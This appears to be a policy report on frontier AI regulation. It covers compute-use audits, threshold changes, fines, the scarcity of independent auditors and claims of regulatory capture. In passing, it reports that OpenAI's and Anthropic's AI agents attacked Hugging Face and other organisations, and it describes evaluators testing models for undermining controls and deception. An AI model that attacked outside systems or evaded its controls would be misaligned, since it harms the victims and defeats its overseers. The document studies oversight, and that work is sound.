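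The company would publish a breakdown of its compute use, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify it. In one illustrative disclosure, research on capabilities takes 64 percent of compute and serving customers takes 19 percent. The report would also give the likely error rate, list any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve, and describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company had classed as unrelated to capabilities.

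The random sample is a fairly powerful check that takes little effort. Projects are sampled in proportion to their compute, so larger ones are more likely to be picked. If a tenth of the compute in that category belongs to capabilities research, a sample of 30 will include at least one misclassified project about 96 percent of the time. If the share is only 2 percent, the chance is about 45 percent for one sample, but about 97 percent for six samples over three months. These odds assume that the auditor recognises a misclassified project, which is less certain when the company writes the description.

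Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would face great pressure to cheat. They especially worry about compute outside the company and capabilities research done under another label, since either can distort the figures without an outright lie. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 percent, even under such pressure.

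That estimate assumes companies adopt the stronger measures as well as the basic logging and audits. It is based on reasoning about a proposed system, not on a trial. In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) say they published quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail".

The 6 percent also concerns how a company divides its compute, not the size of a single training run. If the error is 6 percent of all the company's compute, a company that reports using 15 percent on capabilities might really be using 21 percent. The same error could be far more serious for a compute threshold, because an audit accurate enough to enforce a cap on research could still miss an entire training run. A company running 100,000 H100 chips for a year at 40 percent utilisation performs about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP. Six percent of that is about 7.5 × 10^25, which is more than seven times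 the EU threshold and three quarters of the American one.

The logs could still support a compute threshold with two changes. Research entries would need to name the model that each job trained, which the proposed fields don't require, and the company would need to convert chip-hours into FLOP using the same method as every other developer. Lifland and colleagues found a similar gap in SB 27, which lets each developer choose its own method.

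Dean and Larsen suggest first publishing the figures in the safety frameworks that companies already release under SB 53, then moving them to a channel with more serious liability, such as financial reports. They expect that chief executives and boards would then check the numbers more carefully themselves, to be sure they weren't signing something false.

### When the threshold moves

EU rules require providers to give notice within two weeks of a model meeting the condition for systemic risk. If the Commission lowered the compute threshold, the two weeks would presumably start for every provider whose existing model now exceeded it. Even if providers could send the notice on time, they would need more than two weeks' warning to prepare evaluations.

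California and New York don't require a separate notice when a training run crosses 10^26 FLOP. The authorities learn about a model mainly from the report its developer publishes when releasing it. California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. If the legislature lowered the compute threshold and kept that wording, a company could become a frontier developer because of a model it trained years earlier. Its duty to report incidents would begin immediately, but it would not have to publish a release report until it released a new or substantially modified model.

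When a threshold changes, a legislature has three main options for existing models. The best is to cover models that a company still offers or uses, after a notice period, and to exempt retired ones. The EU's grace period until August 2027 for older models works in a similar way. Covering every model ever trained above the new threshold would include many that nobody uses any more. Covering only training runs that start after the change would give developers a reason to start runs early and to keep building on old models.

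There also has to be a way to remove models from coverage. In the EU, a provider can rebut its model's classification or, if the Commission designated the model individually, ask for a reassessment after six months. The state laws have no such procedure. Under those laws, a developer can stop being a large developer when its revenue falls to $500 million or less, but its status as a frontier developer has no end date.

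A moving threshold could also let a company outlast an investigation. If a frontier-relative threshold rises 4.5-fold a year and the law updates it continuously, a model trained with twice the threshold compute falls out of scope in about five and a half months. The law should therefore keep a company liable for anything it did while a duty applied, and require it to keep answering questions about that period. Otherwise, a developer under investigation would benefit from delaying the process.

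### Penalties

| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who informs the authorities | The provider | The developer | The developer |
| When | Within two weeks of crossing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will | When it releases a new or substantially modified model | The same, plus a disclosure statement from large developers |
| Highest fine | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
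| Who enforces | European Commission | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Since | August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

For a company with yearly revenue of $20 billion, the maximum EU fine would be $600 million. California's maximum for one violation would be $1 million, or 0.005 percent of revenue. The American fines are a larger share of revenue for a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, for which $1 million is 0.2 percent, and a company that breaks several duties can owe several fines. These fines are still small compared with the cost of a large training run, which Heim and Koessler put at about $70 million for 10^26 FLOP.

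The chance of getting caught matters as much as the size of the fine. If a regulator detects one false report in five, a $1 million fine costs a dishonest company $200,000 per false report on average. The company would save money by skipping an annual audit that costs more than that, leaving aside the damage to its reputation. A state can make cheating less profitable by raising the fine or by requiring logs that make false reports easier to detect. SB 27's fines would accumulate daily, so a violation that continued for months would draw a larger penalty.

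The EU can also fine a company for giving the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request. A provider that understates its compute therefore risks a penalty for the false answer as well as for the duties it avoided. Companies that follow an approved code of practice may face lighter scrutiny, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

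### The Commission's planned investigations

The first cases under these powers may concern Anthropic and OpenAI. In October 2026, the Commission sent both companies requests for information about the summer's attacks, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic's attacked three other organisations. It asked for more detail and whether any of the victims were based in the EU. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had so far sent only the requests and was assessing the replies.

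The inquiries concern how the companies assessed and contained risks, and nobody has reported that they involve compute figures. They will still test whether the Act applies to a model during development. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment, and Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disputed the Act's reach. The companies can point to the research exemption, but people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

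If the exemption protects the companies, the Commission will have little power over a model before its release, even when the provider notifies it months in advance that the training run will exceed 10^25 FLOP. The Commission might have to wait until the model reaches the market to enforce the duties that the threshold is supposed to trigger.

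## Requirements when auditors are scarce

Checking a developer's figures usually takes an outside auditor who understands AI training and has permission to see the records. Few people meet both conditions. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, quotes Kevin Frazier, a law professor who teaches some of the skills involved: "the AI universe is a very small one". A legislature can immediately bring more developers under an audit law by voting to lower a threshold, but the number of auditors grows only as fast as organisations can hire and train them.

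### Who needs an auditor

Illinois's SB 315 is the most certain source of demand for auditors. According to Skadden, a large developer must retain an auditor from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The law also has rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes, and on their access to information and the publication of results. Because the revenue test uses the preceding calendar year, several companies could qualify on the same 1 January and all need auditors by about the start of April.

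The White House wants auditors sooner. In a voluntary accord signed in September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. But there is no deadline for finishing the audits, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. A company can therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor.

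Several proposals would give auditors far more work. According to Irwin, a Massachusetts bill, the Mass Wins Act, would require a yearly compliance audit and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risk roughly every four months. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would have auditors judge whether the largest developers' safety practices are good enough, whereas Illinois mainly has them check whether a company kept its own promises. The Great American AI Act, still a discussion draft, would have licensed auditors examine developers twice a year, according to *The Auditor* on thesythesis.ai. California's AB 1 would place state-assigned evaluators inside large developers.

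| Duty or proposal | Work required | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | One audit a year | Law, audits from January 2028 |
| White House accord | Hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 | Voluntary |
| Mass Wins Act | One audit and about three risk evaluations a year | Before the Massachusetts legislature |
| FRONTIER Act | Audits of the largest developers' risk practices | Introduced, unlikely to pass this Congress |
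| Great American AI Act | Two examinations a year | Discussion draft |
| California AB 1 | Evaluators inside large developers | Introduced |

### Who can do the work

The best evidence about the supply of auditors comes from embedded assessors, who are outside organisations' staff working inside an AI company. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, a non-profit evaluator, company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that the company also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face.

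A month later OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine their controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check for behaviour such as deception. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far.

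The same few organisations recur, and even they may not count as auditors. An earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, stated that METR had not intended to claim it had audited anything. Testing a model for deception takes different skills from checking whether a company followed its written procedures. A consulting or accounting firm could do much of the work of checking procedures, so more organisations could probably carry out an Illinois audit than a Massachusetts risk evaluation.

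Requiring auditors to be independent reduces the supply further. *The Auditor* argues that the skills needed to check a frontier model are the skills needed to build one, so every qualified examiner either came from a leading developer or could work for one. For example, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that a lead investigator in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined after the investigation ended, and that it takes no funding from frontier developers. A rule that excluded every such connection would leave very few people to do the work.

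Limited access also reduces audit capacity, because a skilled auditor who can't see the relevant records adds little. Anthropic calls METR's access "employee-like", but Transluce says its own access at OpenAI is not comparable. Apollo's staff can talk freely only with pre-approved employees, and none of OpenAI's assessors can read its internal Slack messages, according to the researcher Sydney Von Arx in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

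### Comparing demand with supply

Both sides of the comparison can use person-months, meaning one person working for one month:

demand = covered developers × audits a year × person-months per audit

supply = qualified, independent staff with access × months each can work in a year

In Apollo's pilot, one thorough assessment took six people four months, or 24 person-months. It covered one subject at one company, so a full audit could take longer. The 24 person-month figure is documented, but most of the other inputs have to be assumed.

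| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered now | 5 | Assumed |
| Developers after the threshold falls | 15 | Assumed tripling |
| Audits per developer | 1 a year | Illinois law |
| Compliance audit | 6 person-months | Assumed |
| In-depth audit | 24 person-months | Length of Apollo's pilot, assumed to be typical |
| Qualified staff with access | 24 | Assumed: METR's six, Apollo's six and two more teams of six |
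| Working time per person | 10 months a year | Assumed |

With these inputs, supply is 24 × 10 = 240 person-months a year. The next table compares this supply with three levels of audit. The third level combines a compliance audit with three in-depth evaluations. It represents the Massachusetts bill, assuming that each evaluation is as long as Apollo's pilot and that each developer has one model to evaluate.

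| Work for each developer in a year | Person-months each | Demand from 5 developers | Demand from 15 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance audit | 6 | 30 (13% of supply) | 90 (38%) |
| In-depth audit | 24 | 120 (50%) | 360 (150%) |
| Compliance audit and three in-depth evaluations | 78 | 390 (163%) | 1,170 (488%) |

The Illinois audit looks manageable even if the number of developers triples from five to 15, provided that it remains a compliance check. If the audits were in-depth, auditors could finish only ten a year, which would be enough for five developers but not for 15. The Massachusetts programme would be too large for the assumed workforce from the start.

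The number of qualified staff is the least certain input. If only the 12 people at METR and Apollo qualify, five in-depth audits would take all of their time, whereas 48 people could handle all 15. If conflicts of interest rule out a quarter of the 24 people, supply falls to 180 person-months, half of what 15 in-depth audits need.

A tripling is a severe but not absurd test. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list includes about a dozen companies with models above 10^25 FLOP, so lowering the American threshold to the EU's level could cover several more developers. In Illinois, the revenue test would exempt many of them from the audit.

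Funding should be easier to find than auditors. AVERI, a non-profit that designs standards for AI audits, wants $13 million to pay for 14 staff and two years of operations, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). That is about $460,000 per person per year. At that rate, the 36 people needed for fifteen in-depth audits would cost about $17 million a year. The Great American AI Act would provide $100 million a year, enough for more than 200 people. But if the workforce of 24 could grow by only 20 percent a year, then whatever the budget, it would take more than two years to reach 36.

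Some audit work may not need people. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units in which AI companies charge for their models. If AI models can read logs reliably, an audit could take fewer person-months. The saving may not last, because, as Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the systems under examination are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

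### Queues, shallow audits and dependence

With 15 developers and capacity for ten in-depth audits a year, each developer would be audited every 18 months on average instead of every 12. Leading companies release new models every few months, so an audit that starts late may examine safeguards for a model that customers no longer use. The developer would also be breaking the law because no auditor was available, and a regulator would find it hard to fine a company for that.

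Auditors could avoid the queue by spending 16 person-months on each developer instead of 24. This is the more worrying outcome, because a shallow audit can produce the same clean report as a thorough one. The law could at least make the difference visible by requiring auditors to publish how many people worked on each audit, for how long, and what they asked to see but could not. Transluce has promised to report what access it requested and what OpenAI declined. Apollo negotiated the right to publicly explain the limits of its work.

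Auditors of frontier AI have less bargaining power than scarce experts normally do, because they have only a handful of possible clients and the client controls the evidence. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who works on its premises. It also pays for the computing, though Transluce takes no fee. METR's Hugging Face inquiry also ran on credits that OpenAI had paid for. An auditor that publishes harsh findings could lose the access it needs for its next project, and with five developers in the market it would have few other clients to turn to. Lowering the threshold to cover 15 developers would make auditors less dependent on any one of them.

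A client can limit the evidence an auditor publishes. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, but readers can't check most of the reasons for those conclusions.

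OpenAI's agreement with Apollo also bars Apollo from publishing what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI entered the arrangement voluntarily, but criticises it for falling short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had promised. A legal duty could set minimum access in advance, which auditors can't do by negotiating individually.

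If a threshold covers 15 developers but there are only enough auditors for ten, a government can raise the threshold until it covers only ten, or postpone the audit requirement. Either change would reduce the demand for auditors without making the developers it exempts any safer. The shortage also gives companies that oppose audits for other reasons a respectable argument for delay.

### Efforts to train and certify auditors

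By early September 2026, California's legislature had passed SB 813, which would set up certification of independent AI verifiers by 2028, when the Illinois audits begin. An earlier California bill, AB 1405, proposed requiring AI auditors to enrol in a public registry and giving people a way to report misconduct. Certification and registration help companies find auditors and help the state exclude bad ones, but neither increases the number of experts. Strict certification could even reduce the supply of auditors at first, while existing evaluators wait for approval.

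The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit evaluators and channel funding to them, making them less dependent on clients. Companies now produce their own safety evaluations or choose the firms that do. A clearinghouse could also assign auditors, so that a developer could not reward a lenient one by rehiring it. It would still need the developer to cooperate on access.

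Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer are working on a federal bill that would have the government do part of the auditing while independent organisations grow. The audit requirement could then take effect before there are enough private auditors. But the government would have to recruit from the same small group of experts, so it would add capacity only if it hired people who would otherwise work for developers or outside AI.

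Announcing an audit duty well in advance can also increase the supply of auditors, if audit firms believe the duty will take effect on the announced date. California's draft of SB 53 would have given the profession until 2030 to prepare, but the final law dropped the audit duty. New York's legislators also removed an audit requirement from the RAISE Act before the governor signed it, according to Irwin. A firm that had hired auditors in response to either bill would have lost the customers it expected. Illinois's deadline is shorter, but it is now law, so it gives firms a better reason to hire than a date in a draft bill.

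### Start dates tied to readiness

Legislators could make the duty start once auditors are ready, instead of guessing when that will be. The EU considered such a rule for another part of its AI Act, the duties on high-risk systems such as software that screens job applicants. Those duties were to begin in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI built into regulated products, but the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late.

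In its Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025, the European Commission therefore suggested that the duties start after it found that standards and other support were available. Companies would then have six months to comply for the listed high-risk uses and 12 months for AI in regulated products. If the Commission made no such finding, the duties would still start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

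Parliament and the Council removed the trigger, mainly for legal certainty, and the law adopted in 2026 uses only the two final dates. The trigger would have left companies unable to plan, because the start depended on a judgement that the Commission could make at any time. It would also have had little effect, because the Commission would have had to act before 2 June 2027, six months before the final date, to bring the duties for listed uses forward at all. Fixed dates rule out an earlier start, but everyone knows them in advance. If the standards are late again, the duties will begin without them unless legislators grant another delay.

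An audit law could use a more precise trigger than "support is available". Illinois, for example, could have started its audits six months after the state had approved auditors with a combined capacity of 120 person-months a year, and no later than January 2029. Anyone could track the published total and estimate the start date. Someone would still have to verify that the approved auditors were independent and had real access, since the number of auditors on a register doesn't show either.

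### The medical device precedent

The EU's medical device rules show what happens when requirements take effect on a fixed date before there are enough auditors. A regulation adopted in 2017 set stricter requirements for devices such as implants. Manufacturers of all but the simplest devices had to obtain new certificates from "notified bodies", which are mostly private organisations that national authorities approve to assess products. The notified bodies also had to qualify again under the new rules, and by January 2023 only 36 had done so.

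More than 21,000 device certificates issued under the old rules were due to expire between January 2023 and May 2024. By October 2022, notified bodies had received 8,120 applications under the new regulation and issued 1,990 certificates. They expected to reach about 7,000 by May 2024 if nothing changed. Hospitals risked losing devices that worked well because notified bodies didn't have time to certify them all.

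In March 2023 Parliament and the Council extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for others. Notified bodies were expected to issue 5,000 more certificates over 19 months, or about 260 a month. At that pace, replacing the remaining 14,000 or so would have taken until late 2028, about four and a half years after May 2024. This estimate is rough because manufacturers would not have replaced every old certificate and the notified bodies were still growing, but it suggests the extension was about the right length.

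To get the extension, a manufacturer had to apply to a notified body by May 2024 and sign an agreement with one by September. An AI audit law should set similar conditions. A developer that had signed a contract with an auditor and handed over its records could wait for the audit without penalty, but one that had done nothing would be in breach.

The pressure to extend the deadline will be weaker in AI. An expired certificate took a medical device off the market, which hurt patients first, whereas under the Illinois law a company without an audit can be fined. Regulators could therefore keep the original date with less harm to the public, but they would have to resist a few very large companies instead of thousands of manufacturers and hospitals.

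### Matching coverage to capacity

Phasing in the duty is the simplest way to avoid a shortage. Suppose in-depth audits start with the five largest developers, expand to ten in the second year and reach all 15 in the third. Demand would be 120, 240 and then 360 person-months. If the workforce grew by the assumed 20 percent a year, supply would be 240, 288 and about 346. Auditors could cover the third-year gap of about 14 person-months by doing some of the work in the first two years. If the statute set the dates, audit firms would know how many clients to expect and when to hire.

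Phasing leaves some developers without an audit for two years. Dividing developers into risk tiers avoids this by varying the depth of audits instead of their timing. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* describes assurance levels from limited to very high, with auditors getting more access and making a more comprehensive assessment at each higher level. In the example, in-depth audits of the five riskiest developers would take 120 person-months and compliance audits of the other ten would take 60. The total of 180 is within the supply of 240, so every developer would get an audit in the first year.

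Auditors could use the remaining 60 person-months for surprise checks. Upgrading a compliance audit to an in-depth one takes 18 more person-months, so they could do this for three of the ten lower-tier developers each year, chosen at random. Each of the ten would then face a 30 percent chance of an in-depth audit each year and would have to keep its records ready for one.

Tiers only work if the regulator can tell which developers are riskiest. A regulator that used only training compute would put a company with efficient but very capable models in the lower tier, so it should also consider benchmark scores, incidents and how companies use their models internally. The random upgrades give some protection against mistakes.

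Regulators could save more auditor time by accepting one audit for several purposes. If three governments each required a separate in-depth audit of the same five developers, the audits would take 360 person-months. A shared audit with a short supplement for each law would take much less time. The governments would first have to agree on what the audit should cover, which is hard when Illinois checks whether companies keep their own promises and Massachusetts wants independent evaluations of risk.

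The most direct approach is to set the number of audited developers by formula:

developers covered = available person-months / person-months per audit

With 240 person-months available and 24 needed per audit, the law would cover ten developers. It would never require more audits than auditors could complete, and coverage would expand as the profession grew. This is the coverage-target rule with the target set by measured audit capacity.

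The main objection to matching audit coverage to the supply of auditors is that it rewards states that fail to train auditors by giving them fewer companies to supervise. Developers could also reduce the supply by hiring auditors themselves. If one company recruited six of the 24 auditors, supply would fall to 180 person-months and coverage would fall from ten developers to seven. A leading AI company could easily afford six salaries, although releasing three developers from audits would also benefit its rivals.

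Nobody has shown that an AI company has hired auditors in order to shrink the supply of independent ones. People also move the other way, and Curi reports that an Anthropic employee recently left to join METR. But developers have ordinary business reasons to want the same experts, and hiring them for those reasons shrinks the supply just as much. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, now one of OpenAI's four assessors, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire declined, but a purchase would have removed a whole organisation from the supply of independent auditors.

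A legislature can partly answer the objection by letting capacity determine the depth and timing of audits but not whether a developer is covered. Every developer above the threshold would need at least a compliance audit, and only in-depth audits would depend on the supply of auditors. Deferrals should expire on a fixed date, so that a government can't leave the shortage in place indefinitely. The law could also charge each developer whose in-depth audit it defers a fee equal to what the audit would have cost, so that companies don't save money when auditors are scarce, and spend the fees on training auditors. An in-depth audit takes 2.4 people a year, or about $1.1 million at AVERI's cost per person. Five deferrals would therefore raise about $5.5 million a year, enough to support 12 people in training.

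## Political influence over thresholds

A developer that wants to avoid an audit can train a smaller model or try to persuade legislators to raise the threshold. Such lobbying is legal, and it is often useful because developers know more than legislators about what a compute figure means. Self-interested advice can still be right, so a company's support for a change isn't enough to discredit the change.

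### Testing for capture

Capture means steering a rule away from its public purpose and toward the interests of a group it regulates. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally acquire regulation and run it for their own benefit. Almost any rule looks captured under a theory that broad. Carpenter and Moss (2014) set a higher standard of proof in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. Anyone alleging capture must say what the public interest required and show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interests, that the industry sought the change, and that it had enough influence to have plausibly caused it.

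Suppose a state raises its compute threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, which exempts twelve models. If tests had found all twelve harmless, the change served the law's purpose, even if the developers asked for it. If officials relied on a bad forecast that no company had promoted, they made an ordinary mistake. Regulatory capture becomes the best explanation if nobody tested the models, the developers asked for the change in private, and the state gave no reasons.

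People who disagree only about risk should be able to name a test result that would change their minds. Another useful check is whether they apply the same argument when the burden falls on someone else.

Companies can influence a threshold at five points.

| Decision | How it can favour a company | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | A compute test leaves out efficient models, and a revenue test leaves out developers with few sales | Which companies each indicator would cover in the same year |
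| Number | The line falls just above the company's own models | Models that a change adds or removes |
| Who may change it | A slow procedure preserves a number that suits the company | Who asked to take the power away from an official |
| Who publishes the data | Developers withhold figures or pay the organisation that estimates them | Funding and data agreements |
| Who pays the auditors | A lenient auditor gets hired again | Contracts, and how often clients change auditors |

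Epoch AI, the source of most public compute estimates, took money from OpenAI to build a mathematics benchmark, and acknowledged in January 2025 that it should have been more open about the funding. Nobody has shown that the money affected its compute estimates, but if a law relied on Epoch alone, regulators would have no way to check.

### Who shaped SB 53

California's Senate passed SB 53 by 37 votes to none, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection approved an earlier version 10 to 0. The bill returned to the committee on 11 September 2025 with amendments that had appeared in print only the week before. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

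Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill. Its registered supporters included unions, the University of California, many AI safety groups and Anthropic, the only leading AI developer among them. The opponents included the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, the Chamber of Progress and the Consumer Technology Association. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it further. All the registered opponents were associations, so the list doesn't show which AI developers wanted the bill weakened.

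Several of the amendments, which the committee attributed to opponents' concerns, also affect how easily California can revise its thresholds later.

| Change to the bill | Effect on later revisions |
|---|---|
| Revenue test rises from $100 million to $500 million | New York and Illinois adopted the same figure, so lowering it everywhere takes three laws |
| Yearly advice replaces the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition | Only the legislature can change the thresholds |
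| Models below the compute line drop out | The state gets fewer reports on the models it would need to study before lowering the line |
| Some kinds of incident count only if they cause actual harm | Near misses, which could justify a revision, may go unreported |
| Audits planned from 2030 disappear | Nobody independent has to check developers' compliance |
| Contractors lose whistleblower protection | Outside auditors and testers take a greater risk if they report a problem |
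| Maximum penalty falls from $10 million to $1 million | Withholding information costs less |

The loss of the Attorney General's power probably matters most, because the Attorney General could have used it to set a lower compute threshold for well-funded companies with efficient models, such as Anthropic.

*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that tech industry lobbying had weakened the law. The committee's account supports this in general, but the letters it quotes don't explain the new revenue figure. The Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the computer association objected to the revenue test itself. They argued that small developers can also build dangerous models, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek. Anthropic, by contrast, praised the exemptions for smaller companies. Its earlier proposal suggested a cutoff of about $100 million in revenue,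 or about $1 billion in research or capital spending, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*.

None of these groups publicly asked for $500 million, and the committee doesn't say who did. The amendments therefore meet only part of Carpenter and Moss's test. They made the law less burdensome and harder to revise, and addressed opponents' concerns, but no public record links a particular company to a particular change. A less troubling explanation is that the governor had vetoed a stricter bill a year earlier, and the bill's author needed one that the governor would sign.

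### Anthropic, Sacks and the 10^25 line

In its Advanced AI Framework of June 2026, Anthropic proposed covering developers that train models above 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, this would cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta.

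A draft bill based on the framework leaked in October. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, responded that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On 30 November Dario Amodei published a plan for federal legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI may improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture" (VandeHei and Allen, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, 2026).

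Sacks mainly argues that compliance has fixed costs, which large companies can absorb and start-ups can't. A rough calculation supports the general point. At AVERI's cost per person, one in-depth audit would cost about $1.1 million and the Massachusetts programme about $3.6 million.

| Developer's yearly revenue | One in-depth audit | Compliance audit and three evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 5.5% of revenue | 18% |
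| $500 million | 0.22% | 0.72% |
| $20 billion | 0.006% | 0.018% |

The developer's own staff time would be an additional cost. As a share of revenue, the burden is 40 times as large for a $500 million company as for a $20 billion one. But the company with $20 million in revenue, which would bear the largest burden, would be exempt under the June framework unless it spent more than $1 billion a year on research.

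Sacks's word "eventually" is harder to answer. The two dollar figures and the compute figure are fixed, while AI revenue is growing and chips are getting cheaper. Companies that are small today could cross all three thresholds within a few years without getting any closer to the frontier. Anthropic's framework mentions that a capability threshold may make sense later, but only to catch dangerous models that need less compute. It would need a separate rule to exempt companies that have fallen behind.

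Sacks also worries about the many small custom models that businesses build. If a law counts the original model's compute toward every modified version, a company that lightly fine-tunes a large open model could exceed 10^25 FLOP. Legislators could prevent this with a separate limit for modifications, as the EU has done. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates, by contrast, fear small models that anyone can download and customize.

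Sacks's comparison with leading models is less persuasive. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his argument that 10^25 FLOP is about one-hundredth of the 10^27 FLOP associated with those models. But Anthropic's 2026 models show that a model can be at the frontier with less than ten times the proposed threshold.

Anthropic's best reply is that the lower threshold would probably burden it more than its rivals. This is plausible because its efficient models fall below the current American thresholds. Most of the companies on The Next Web's list are large enough that they probably have duties under state law already, so a 10^25 threshold would mainly cover more models rather than more companies. Anthropic's rivals haven't published the figures needed to tell whether the change would add more of Anthropic's models than of anyone else's. OpenAI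 made eight of the 33 models at or above 10^25 on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, which gives some reason to doubt Anthropic's claim.

A company can also accept a loss because its competitors will lose more. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. Support from safety groups doesn't rule out a commercial motive either. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that both Baptists, who had moral reasons, and bootleggers, who gained customers, supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales. Amodei (2026) acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic's advocacy brings accusations of regulatory capture. Sacks also has business ties, as a co-founder of Craft Ventures, which invests in start-ups.

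Other clauses of the leaked draft are better evidence of self-interest than the compute figure. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 defines as catastrophic, and would have overridden some state AI laws. Hashim argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) that the draft might make it legally harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model.

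Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the company had written its published ideas as a bill because policymakers wanted them in that form. He added that the draft left out some things Anthropic wants, according to a statement quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. The company soon promised to revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. By late November, Amodei was arguing that federal law should mostly set a minimum, that states should be free to go further, and that compliance should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with these positions in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

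Sacks thought the draft covered too many companies, and safety advocates thought it gave the government too little power. Both could be right, because a law with wide coverage and weak powers would suit a large developer. But there is little evidence of regulatory capture in the 10^25 threshold. The size test exempts the start-ups that Sacks wants to protect, at least for now, and the threshold would cover Anthropic's own models.

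Regulators could provide better evidence by publishing what compliance costs companies of different sizes and which companies and models a 10^25 threshold would add. Sacks could say whether he would accept that threshold if the size tests rose with the market, so that start-ups stayed exempt. If not, his real objection is to regulating large developers. Anthropic could say whether it would still want the threshold if it turned out to add mostly Anthropic's own models and leave its closest rivals untouched. If so, the charge of capture would be much weaker.

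### When Congress raised a bank threshold

American bank regulation shows how hard it is to settle on a threshold, even after a financial crisis. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 imposed stricter rules on banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018 Congress raised the main threshold to $250 billion, but let the Federal Reserve keep applying stricter rules to banks above $100 billion. The Fed wrote lighter rules for most of those banks in 2019.

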